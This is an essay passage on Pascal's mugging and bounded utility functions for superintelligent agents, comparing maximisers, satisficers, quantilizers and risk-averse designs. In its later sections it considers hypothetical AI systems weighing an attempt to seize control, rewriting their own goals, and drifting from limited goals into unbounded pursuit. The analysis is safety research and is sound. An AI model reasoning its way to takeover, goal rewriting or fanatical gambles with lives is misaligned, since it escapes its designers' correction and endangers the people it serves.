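When Pascal refuses the mugger, he mostly affects himself. A superintelligence might decide what happens to everyone, and a participant in the discussion of Sotala's post thought it therefore needed different values from a person's. People's utility functions, so far as they have them, are probably bounded. But the participant didn't want an AI to care less about them and the people close to them just because a billion others were already doing well.

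The size of this effect depends on where the ceiling is. With the function above, once a billion people are safe, saving one more is worth 83 per cent as much as saving the first. Once eight billion are safe, it is worth 31 per cent as much. If the designer replaces 10^10 in the formula with 10^20, the value of saving one more person at eight billion falls by less than one part in a billion, but the agent will then pay muggers even when it has much lower credence in their claims.

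Even with the lower ceiling, the agent doesn't single anyone out. It always prefers saving more people to saving fewer, and each person's life counts for less only because the others are safe. This lower weight matters when the agent gambles with lives or trades them against something else, and an agent in charge of a civilisation would constantly do both.

A designer could avoid the reduction by putting a ceiling on each person's welfare and adding the results. If everyone's welfare runs from 0 to 1, the total for eight billion people can't exceed eight billion, and improving one person's life counts the same however well the others are doing. This fits Bostrom's claim that people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. An agent that valued galaxies in proportion to their number would be indifferent between the two, so it would serve people with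 that preference badly.

The total is bounded only if the number of people is. Yudkowsky's mugger threatens to create 3^^^^3 new people, and if the agent counts them, the total has no upper limit. The agent could dismiss the threat by counting only people who already exist, but it would then also ignore everyone who will be born later.

Another commenter suggested that the number of lives that matter might have a limit. They imagined a billion planets whose inhabitants all lead the same lives, and a billion planets with different people on each. Destroying one planet instantly and painlessly seemed less awful to them in the first case, because copies of what was lost would remain. The commenter also doubted that 3^^^3 genuinely different lives were possible.

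That doubt seems justified. If a complete description of a life takes at most 10^20 bits, there are no more than about 2^(10^20) different lives. That number has some 30 billion billion digits, but it is far smaller than 3^^^3. An agent that cared only about distinct lives would therefore have bounded utility without valuing the eight-billionth person any less than the first. But the bound would be far too high to protect the agent, because multiplying the number of possible lives by 10^-301, the prior probability of a 1,000-bit mugging, still leaves an astronomical number.

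### Conduct that people recognise

The scale of a superintelligence's decisions can also be a reason to keep its conduct close to that of ordinary people. Suppose a machine let a billion people die for a one in 10^100 chance of something better. An outside observer couldn't tell whether it had reasoned correctly from the values its designers gave it, malfunctioned, or been tricked. If its designers expect it never to do such things, they can treat the first sign of such an act as a fault. Freeman suggested there may be a reason people don't trust fanatics.

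*Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence* discusses a proposal to base a machine's morality on an extrapolation from the moral taboos of some well-respected people. The post treats this as a reasonable approach, but not one that settles the wider debate about controlling AI. Most respected people would consider it monstrous to sacrifice a city to a hypothetical god, so the machine wouldn't do it, even if its calculations favoured it. But the designers would have to choose whom to respect, and many admired people in history made great sacrifices for gods. Few taboos cover how to design a successor or divide up a galaxy.

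Bostrom gives a further reason for restraint, based on gods that are likely to exist. If there is a cosmic host, it may judge how a newcomer makes decisions as well as what it decides, and he suggests that a "hard maximizing mindset" might itself be wrong. An agent that took this seriously would behave more modestly *because* it believed in powerful beings.

A designer could forbid certain actions without bounding the agent's utility function. But an agent with unbounded utility would then have an enormous incentive to find actions the rules failed to cover, and a bound would reduce that incentive.

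Giving an AI a bounded utility function also risks getting human values wrong. A commenter on Sotala's post said that we don't know whether our values are bounded, and that if an AI had the chance to help 3^^^3 people, it should. His opponent replied that no such situation would ever have a high probability, and that asking him to adopt a utility function to suit it was "trying to mug me". The first commenter asked whether such a situation would still be improbable if physicists discovered laws that allowed infinite computing power.

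A low ceiling on the agent's utility function could waste most of what was possible, but only if someone made a discovery that nobody has made yet. An agent with no ceiling could sacrifice the people now alive to an unlikely god soon after its designers switched it on. It would be safer to start with a ceiling and raise it if the discovery came, provided the agent let its designers change its utility function.

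## What an agent with bounded utility would do

People who recommend a ceiling on utility want an agent that nobody can exploit, and the ceiling works very well against one kind of exploitation. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* describes the philosopher Vann McGee's proof that an agent with unbounded utility can be led to accept an endless series of bets that each look favourable but together are certain to lose.

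In a simple version, a bookmaker tosses a coin until it lands heads and offers these bets in advance:

| Bet | The agent loses | The agent wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 unit if the first toss is tails | 3 units if the first heads is on toss 1 |
| 2 | 4 units if the first heads is on toss 1 | 12 units if it is on toss 2 |
| 3 | 13 units if it is on toss 2 | 34 units if it is on toss 3 |
| 4 | 35 units if it is on toss 3 | 86 units if it is on toss 4 |

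The second bet has an expected value of (12 × 1/4) − (4 × 1/2) = 1 unit, and so does every other bet in the series, so the agent takes them all. But whichever toss gives the first heads, the agent loses its winnings and one more unit on the next bet. If the first heads comes on toss 3, for example, it wins 34 units on the third bet, loses 35 on the fourth and loses 1 on the first, for a net loss of 2 units. If no prize can be worth more than 1,000 units, the bookmaker runs out of large enough prizes within ten bets, and the agent is left with a set of bets whose total expected value is positive.

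McGee accepted that nobody could ever take infinitely many bets, but he thought it would be surprising if rationality depended on that. A mugger, however, needs only one bet, and whether a ceiling on utility protects the agent from him depends on the probabilities and utilities involved.

### Where to put the ceiling

With U(n) = n/(n + K) and K = 10^10, an agent that has saved nobody yet pays the mugger five dollars if its credence in his promise is above 10^-13. Raising K to 10^13 lowers that threshold to 10^-16, the credence that Bostrom's Pascal gave his mugger. If the designer raises K any further, so that each additional life keeps nearly its full value up to a larger total, an agent with Pascal's credence pays the mugger.

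A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* asked how anyone would find the right bound. The commenter said that a practical figure looks like scope insensitivity, while one so large that it needs up-arrow notation makes no practical difference. The post's author would set the bound above any hopes for humanity's future with a well-behaved superintelligence, but not wildly so. If those hopes ran to 10^30 lives, the five-dollar threshold would be 10^-33, and Pascal's mugger would succeed easily.

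An agent with a lower ceiling can still take real dangers seriously. Even the lowest estimate of the chance that a planet-killing asteroid hits the Earth this century, one in 10 million, is a million times higher than the 10^-13 threshold. So a designer could choose a ceiling that makes the agent take asteroids seriously and ignore most muggers, provided its credences in the muggers' claims really are that low.

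### Guarding a trillion lives

Now suppose the agent has done well, and 10^12 people are safe. Its utility is 10^12 / (10^12 + 10^10), or about 0.9901. It has a chance to double the number of people, which would raise its utility to about 0.9950, but if the attempt fails, everyone dies. If r is the probability of failure, the agent should try only if

(1 − r) × 0.9950 > 0.9901,

which means r must be below about 0.5 per cent. An agent that counted every life equally would accept any risk below 50 per cent.

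| People already safe | Largest risk of losing everyone that the agent accepts to double the number | Largest risk it accepts for any number of extra people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | almost 50% | 99.99% |
| 8 billion | 28% | 56% |
| 10^12 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 10^15 | 0.0005% | 0.001% |

The same arithmetic has an uglier consequence. If two trillion people are alive and some danger threatens to kill them all, the agent would sacrifice one trillion of them to remove the danger once its probability exceeded 0.5 per cent. The agent that counts lives equally would do this only if the probability exceeded 50 per cent.

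Still, the caution in the table is easier to defend than the alternative. An agent that counts lives equally would accept a 49 per cent risk of losing everyone for a 51 per cent chance of doubling the population, and then accept the same gamble again. Few people would want to live under a ruler who took even one such gamble, and after ten the chance that anybody was still alive would be about 0.1 per cent.

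A participant in the discussion of Freeman's post worried instead that if the universe turned out to be much larger than anyone thought, an AI might decide it already had 99.999 per cent of achievable utility and needn't bother to expand or help people live longer. In our example, the agent reaches that point when 10^15 people are safe.

But a maximiser still pursues a small remaining gain, and it may also have reason to expand to protect the people it already has. If a trillion people are safe for now but face a 2 per cent chance of all being killed, spreading them over several planets might halve that chance. The agent would value halving it as much as adding any number of new people.

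Even at 10^12 people, an agent with bounded utility values saving a thousand more about a thousand times as much as saving one more, so it chooses between rescues just as it did before. The commenter who asked about the bound feared that success would bring "utility death", a state of caring less and less about each new thing until nothing seemed to matter, but that confuses a utility function with a mood.

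### Muggings that still work

A reader of Benya's 2012 LessWrong post *Pascal's Mugging for bounded utility functions* advised muggers to wait until the agent had nearly reached the upper bound of its utility. Such an agent has almost nothing left to gain, but the ordinary uses of five dollars lose value even faster than the mugger's offer does.

| People already safe | Credence at which the agent pays for a vast promise | Credence at which it pays to stop a threat to kill everyone |
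|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 6 × 10^-14 | 7 × 10^-14 |
| 10^12 | 10^-15 | 10^-17 |
| 10^15 | 10^-18 | 10^-23 |

Each tenfold increase in the population eventually makes one more rescue worth a hundredth as much to the agent. The utility it could still gain before reaching its ceiling shrinks only tenfold, and the utility it could lose hardly changes. So at Pascal's credence of 10^-16, the agent won't pay today, but once it has a trillion people to protect, it will pay anyone who threatens them. At the same credence, it will still refuse someone who only promises to create more people.

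One contributor considered subtracting whatever the agent can't change before calculating utility, but worried that this might make the agent's preferences circular. If the agent also treated the people already safe as its zero point, it would lose the caution shown in the earlier table, because it would value each additional trillion people as if they were the first.

U(n) must also take negative values, because Yudkowsky's mugger threatens to create people to kill them. The obvious choice is to give the suffering of n people a utility of −n/(n + K), which never falls below −1.

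The floor on utility also has a drawback. Suppose a coin toss saves one person on heads and causes 10^21 people to be tortured on tails. The agent would prefer a toss that saves two people on heads and causes 10^30 to be tortured on tails. Both tails outcomes are so close to the floor of −1 that the difference between them matters to the agent only a tenth as much as saving one life.

A mugger can also cast doubt on the agent's belief that its utility is near the upper bound. Suppose 10^20 people seem to be safe, but he claims that nearly all of them are an illusion and that the only real people are a trillion in mortal danger. He offers to rescue the trillion if the agent sacrifices half of the people it thinks are safe. If he is lying, complying kills 5 × 10^19 people but lowers the agent's utility by only 10^-10, whereas if he is telling the truth, complying raises it by 0.99. The agent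 therefore complies if it thinks the probability that he is telling the truth is above about one in ten billion. An agent that counted every life equally would refuse unless it was almost certain that he was telling the truth.

Another critic imagined an AI running a civilisation of a trillion people. Somebody who dislikes Joe tells the AI that Joe is about to destroy the civilisation and that only killing him at once will stop him. In the AI's place, our agent would kill Joe if the accusation raised its estimate of the probability of catastrophe by just one part in 100 trillion. Anyone could then get anyone else killed by making such an accusation.

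The reply in that discussion was that any agent will sacrifice a few people to protect enough others, whether or not its utility is bounded. That is true, and an agent that counts lives equally would kill Joe on a rumour with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true. But the bound makes our agent willing to act on a rumour that is a hundred times less likely.

### Bounded and still fanatical

An agent with bounded utility might not care about finite goods at all. Schlesinger's tie-breaker for Pascal's wager relies on a scale that assigns 1 to any infinite reward and 0 to everything else. The scale is bounded, so de Blanc's theorems don't apply to it. But an agent that used it would sacrifice the Earth to raise the probability of an infinite reward by one in 10^100, because the Earth is worth nothing to it. Beckstead and Thomas call theories with this kind of preference "infinity-obsessed".

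So the agent's choices depend on which outcomes take up most of the utility scale. A designer might reserve 99.9 per cent of the scale for finite numbers of lives, using U(n), and the last 0.1 per cent for an infinite payout. This agent would never trade the present population for a tiny chance of an infinite payout, since even a guaranteed one would add only 0.001 to its utility.

Once finite goods are nearly used up, however, the part of the utility range reserved for infinite payouts mostly determines what the agent does. With 10^20 people safe, all the finite improvements still possible are together worth about 10^-10, the same as a one in 10 million chance of an infinite payout. One of Benya's readers expected that after enough fun, such an agent would put all its resources into trying to get infinite fun. It would at least leave alone the people who are already safe, unless using their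 resources made the infinite payout likely enough to be worth the loss.

### When the agent doubts its own ceiling

A designer may not know whether the values the agent is supposed to serve are bounded, and the agent may share that doubt. Suppose it is almost sure that U(n) is right but gives a one in a million chance to the view that every life is worth 10^-10, the value U(n) gives the first one. If it averages the two, the extra term is

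10^-6 × 10^-10 × n = 10^-16 × n.

If the agent gives the mugger's promise a credence of 10^-16, the mugger now needs to offer only 10^19 lives, because 10^-16 × 10^-16 × 10^19 = 10^-13, which is the value of the five dollars.

One answer is that the average is the agent's real utility function, so the average needs a bound. This is easy to arrange if the agent is unsure only about where the ceiling is. Suppose the possible ceilings, measured in lives, are 10^10, 10^13, 10^16 and so on, each a thousand times higher than the last. If the agent thinks each is 2,000 times less likely than the one before, their contributions to the average halve at every step and add up to about 2 × 10^10 lives. If it thinks each is only 500 times less likely, the contributions double at every step, and the average has no ceiling.

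The bounded-utility answer requires the agent to give a probability of exactly zero to views with no ceiling, or to combine views in some other way. Rescaling every view to run from 0 to 1 before averaging doesn't work, because no finite rescaling can fit an unbounded scale into that range. The designer could apply a ceiling after averaging, but this would overrule the agent's uncertainty instead of representing it.

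### An agent that changes its own utility function

A superintelligent agent might fix the problem itself. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) consider an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that cares only about making paperclips. A stranger claims to control an infinite universe and threatens to eradicate paperclips everywhere unless the AGI hands over a tiny amount of resources. A credence of 10^-12 in the stranger's claim would be enough to make the AGI comply. Miller and colleagues suggest that the AGI might change its utility function so that giving in to such threats no longer maximised its utility.

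An agent normally has a strong reason to leave its goals alone. If it asks whether to start making thumbtacks, it judges the change by how many paperclips will result. Miller and colleagues say that a change usually makes sense only if three conditions hold:

- The agent expects to do better by the standard of its *old* utility function.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Others can at least partly observe its utility function, for instance by reading its code.

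The idea works best against a blackmailer who wants the money and can see that he won't get it. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* similarly says that agents known never to give in will receive fewer threats. But its author knows of no good way to deal with beings that want to mug you whatever you do.

The first condition is hard for an agent with unbounded utility to meet. Suppose the agent values every life equally and gives a credence of 10^-16 to a threat against 10^30 people. If it makes itself immune and a real mugger would still carry out the threat, the expected loss is 10^14 lives. Even if immunity would persuade a real mugger to give up 999 times out of 1,000, the expected loss is still 10^11 lives, compared with five dollars if it pays. By the standard it had before any change, the agent should stay vulnerable unless its refusal would deter real muggers almost perfectly. An agent that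 uses U(n) and has nobody to protect yet would refuse this threat without changing itself.

An agent immune to threats could still be swayed by promises, and it would need to be able to recognize threats. Miller and colleagues point out that a barista who withholds a latte until you pay $3.95 is also demanding money and threatening you with a worse outcome. An agent that refused all such demands couldn't buy coffee, or pay off some of its enemies when that was sensible.

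Allowing the agent to rewrite its goals is dangerous in other ways. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each agrees to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. Both agree, because the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips under the values they now share. The paperclip maximiser now wants to destroy paperclips, even though it approved each change. It could have prevented this by accepting only changes that were improvements according to *all* its past utility functions. A designer who gave an agent a ceiling on its utility would want a similar safeguard, since the agent might otherwise bargain the ceiling away.

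### Satisficers, quantilizers and risk-averse systems

Some designs limit how hard an agent pursues its goal. The oldest is the *satisficer*, a term from the economist Herbert Simon. It takes the first action it finds whose expected utility is good enough. If keeping five dollars is good enough, it may keep them. But if its utility is unbounded, paying the mugger is also good enough, so its choice depends on which action it considers first. If no ordinary action is good enough, paying the mugger may be the first action it finds that is.

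An agent is still a maximiser if its target is built into its utility function, which gives 1 to any outcome in which at least a million people are safe and 0 to all others. After saving a million people, it will use whatever resources it can get to raise its confidence that they are safe from 99.9999 per cent to 99.99999 per cent, and it will pay a mugger who seems able to affect the last decimal place.

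Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposed a different limit. A quantilizer starts with a *base distribution*, the probability that a trusted source, such as a typical person, would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the best 1 per cent of that distribution, or another chosen fraction. With 1 per cent, no action can be more than 100 times as likely as it was for the trusted source.

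Suppose one person in a million would pay the mugger. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1 per cent of what people would do pays only one time in 10,000, even if its utility is unbounded and it ranks paying first. But if 2 per cent of people would pay, paying fills the whole top 1 per cent, and the quantilizer pays every time. The insurance experiments suggest that a frightening enough threat could make that many people pay. A bounded utility function helps here, because paying no longer ranks near the top when the agent's credence in the threat is low enough.

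Taylor's argument was theoretical, but developers of language models use a rough equivalent when they have a model write 100 answers and select the highest-scoring one. An answer the model would give one time in a million is then selected at most about one time in 10,000.

More recent work tries to make AI systems averse to risk, partly because a risk-averse system might be safer even if its goals were wrong. Suppose such a system's utility for x billion dollars is x/(x + 1), and an attempt to seize control of everything has a 70 per cent chance of success. The attempt is worth at most 0.7 to the system. If people credibly offer it four billion dollars to cooperate, which is worth 0.8, it should take the money. A system that valued each dollar equally would try to seize control.

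*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* found that further training changed models' risk preferences more reliably than prompts or worked examples did. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* altered a model's choices by changing its internal activations as it ran. We can't infer from either result what a trained model would do at odds of one in 10 quadrillion, and the inconsistent St. Petersburg bids that Huang and colleagues collected give some reason to doubt that the effect of training would hold there.

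A model may also understand a limited goal but fail to keep to it. Roland Pihlakas and colleagues tested this in *BioBlue* (2025), which gave language models tasks such as keeping a quantity near a target over many steps. Some models managed this at first, then drifted into increasing the quantity without limit.

The choice of formula matters as much as the training. Economists often describe risk aversion with the function 1 − e^(−x), where x is the amount gained or lost. The function has a ceiling of 1, so an agent with a credence of 10^-16 in a mugger's promise won't give up even one unit for it, however large the promised reward. But the function has no floor, and a loss of just 50 units has a utility of about −5 × 10^21. At the same credence, a threat to take 50 units lowers expected utility by about 500,000, so the agent will give up one unit to avoid it. An agent that counted every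 unit equally would refuse.

The table shows how these designs respond to a mugger whose claim has a credence of 10^-16.

| Design | Vast promise | Vast threat |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser of U(n) with a floor, nobody yet safe | Refuses | Refuses |
| The same maximiser, a trillion people safe | Refuses | Pays |
| Satisficer with unbounded utility | Could do either | Could do either |
| Quantilizer with unbounded utility, if one person in a million would pay | Pays one time in 10,000 | Pays one time in 10,000 |
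| Risk-averse agent using 1 − e^(−x) | Refuses | Pays |
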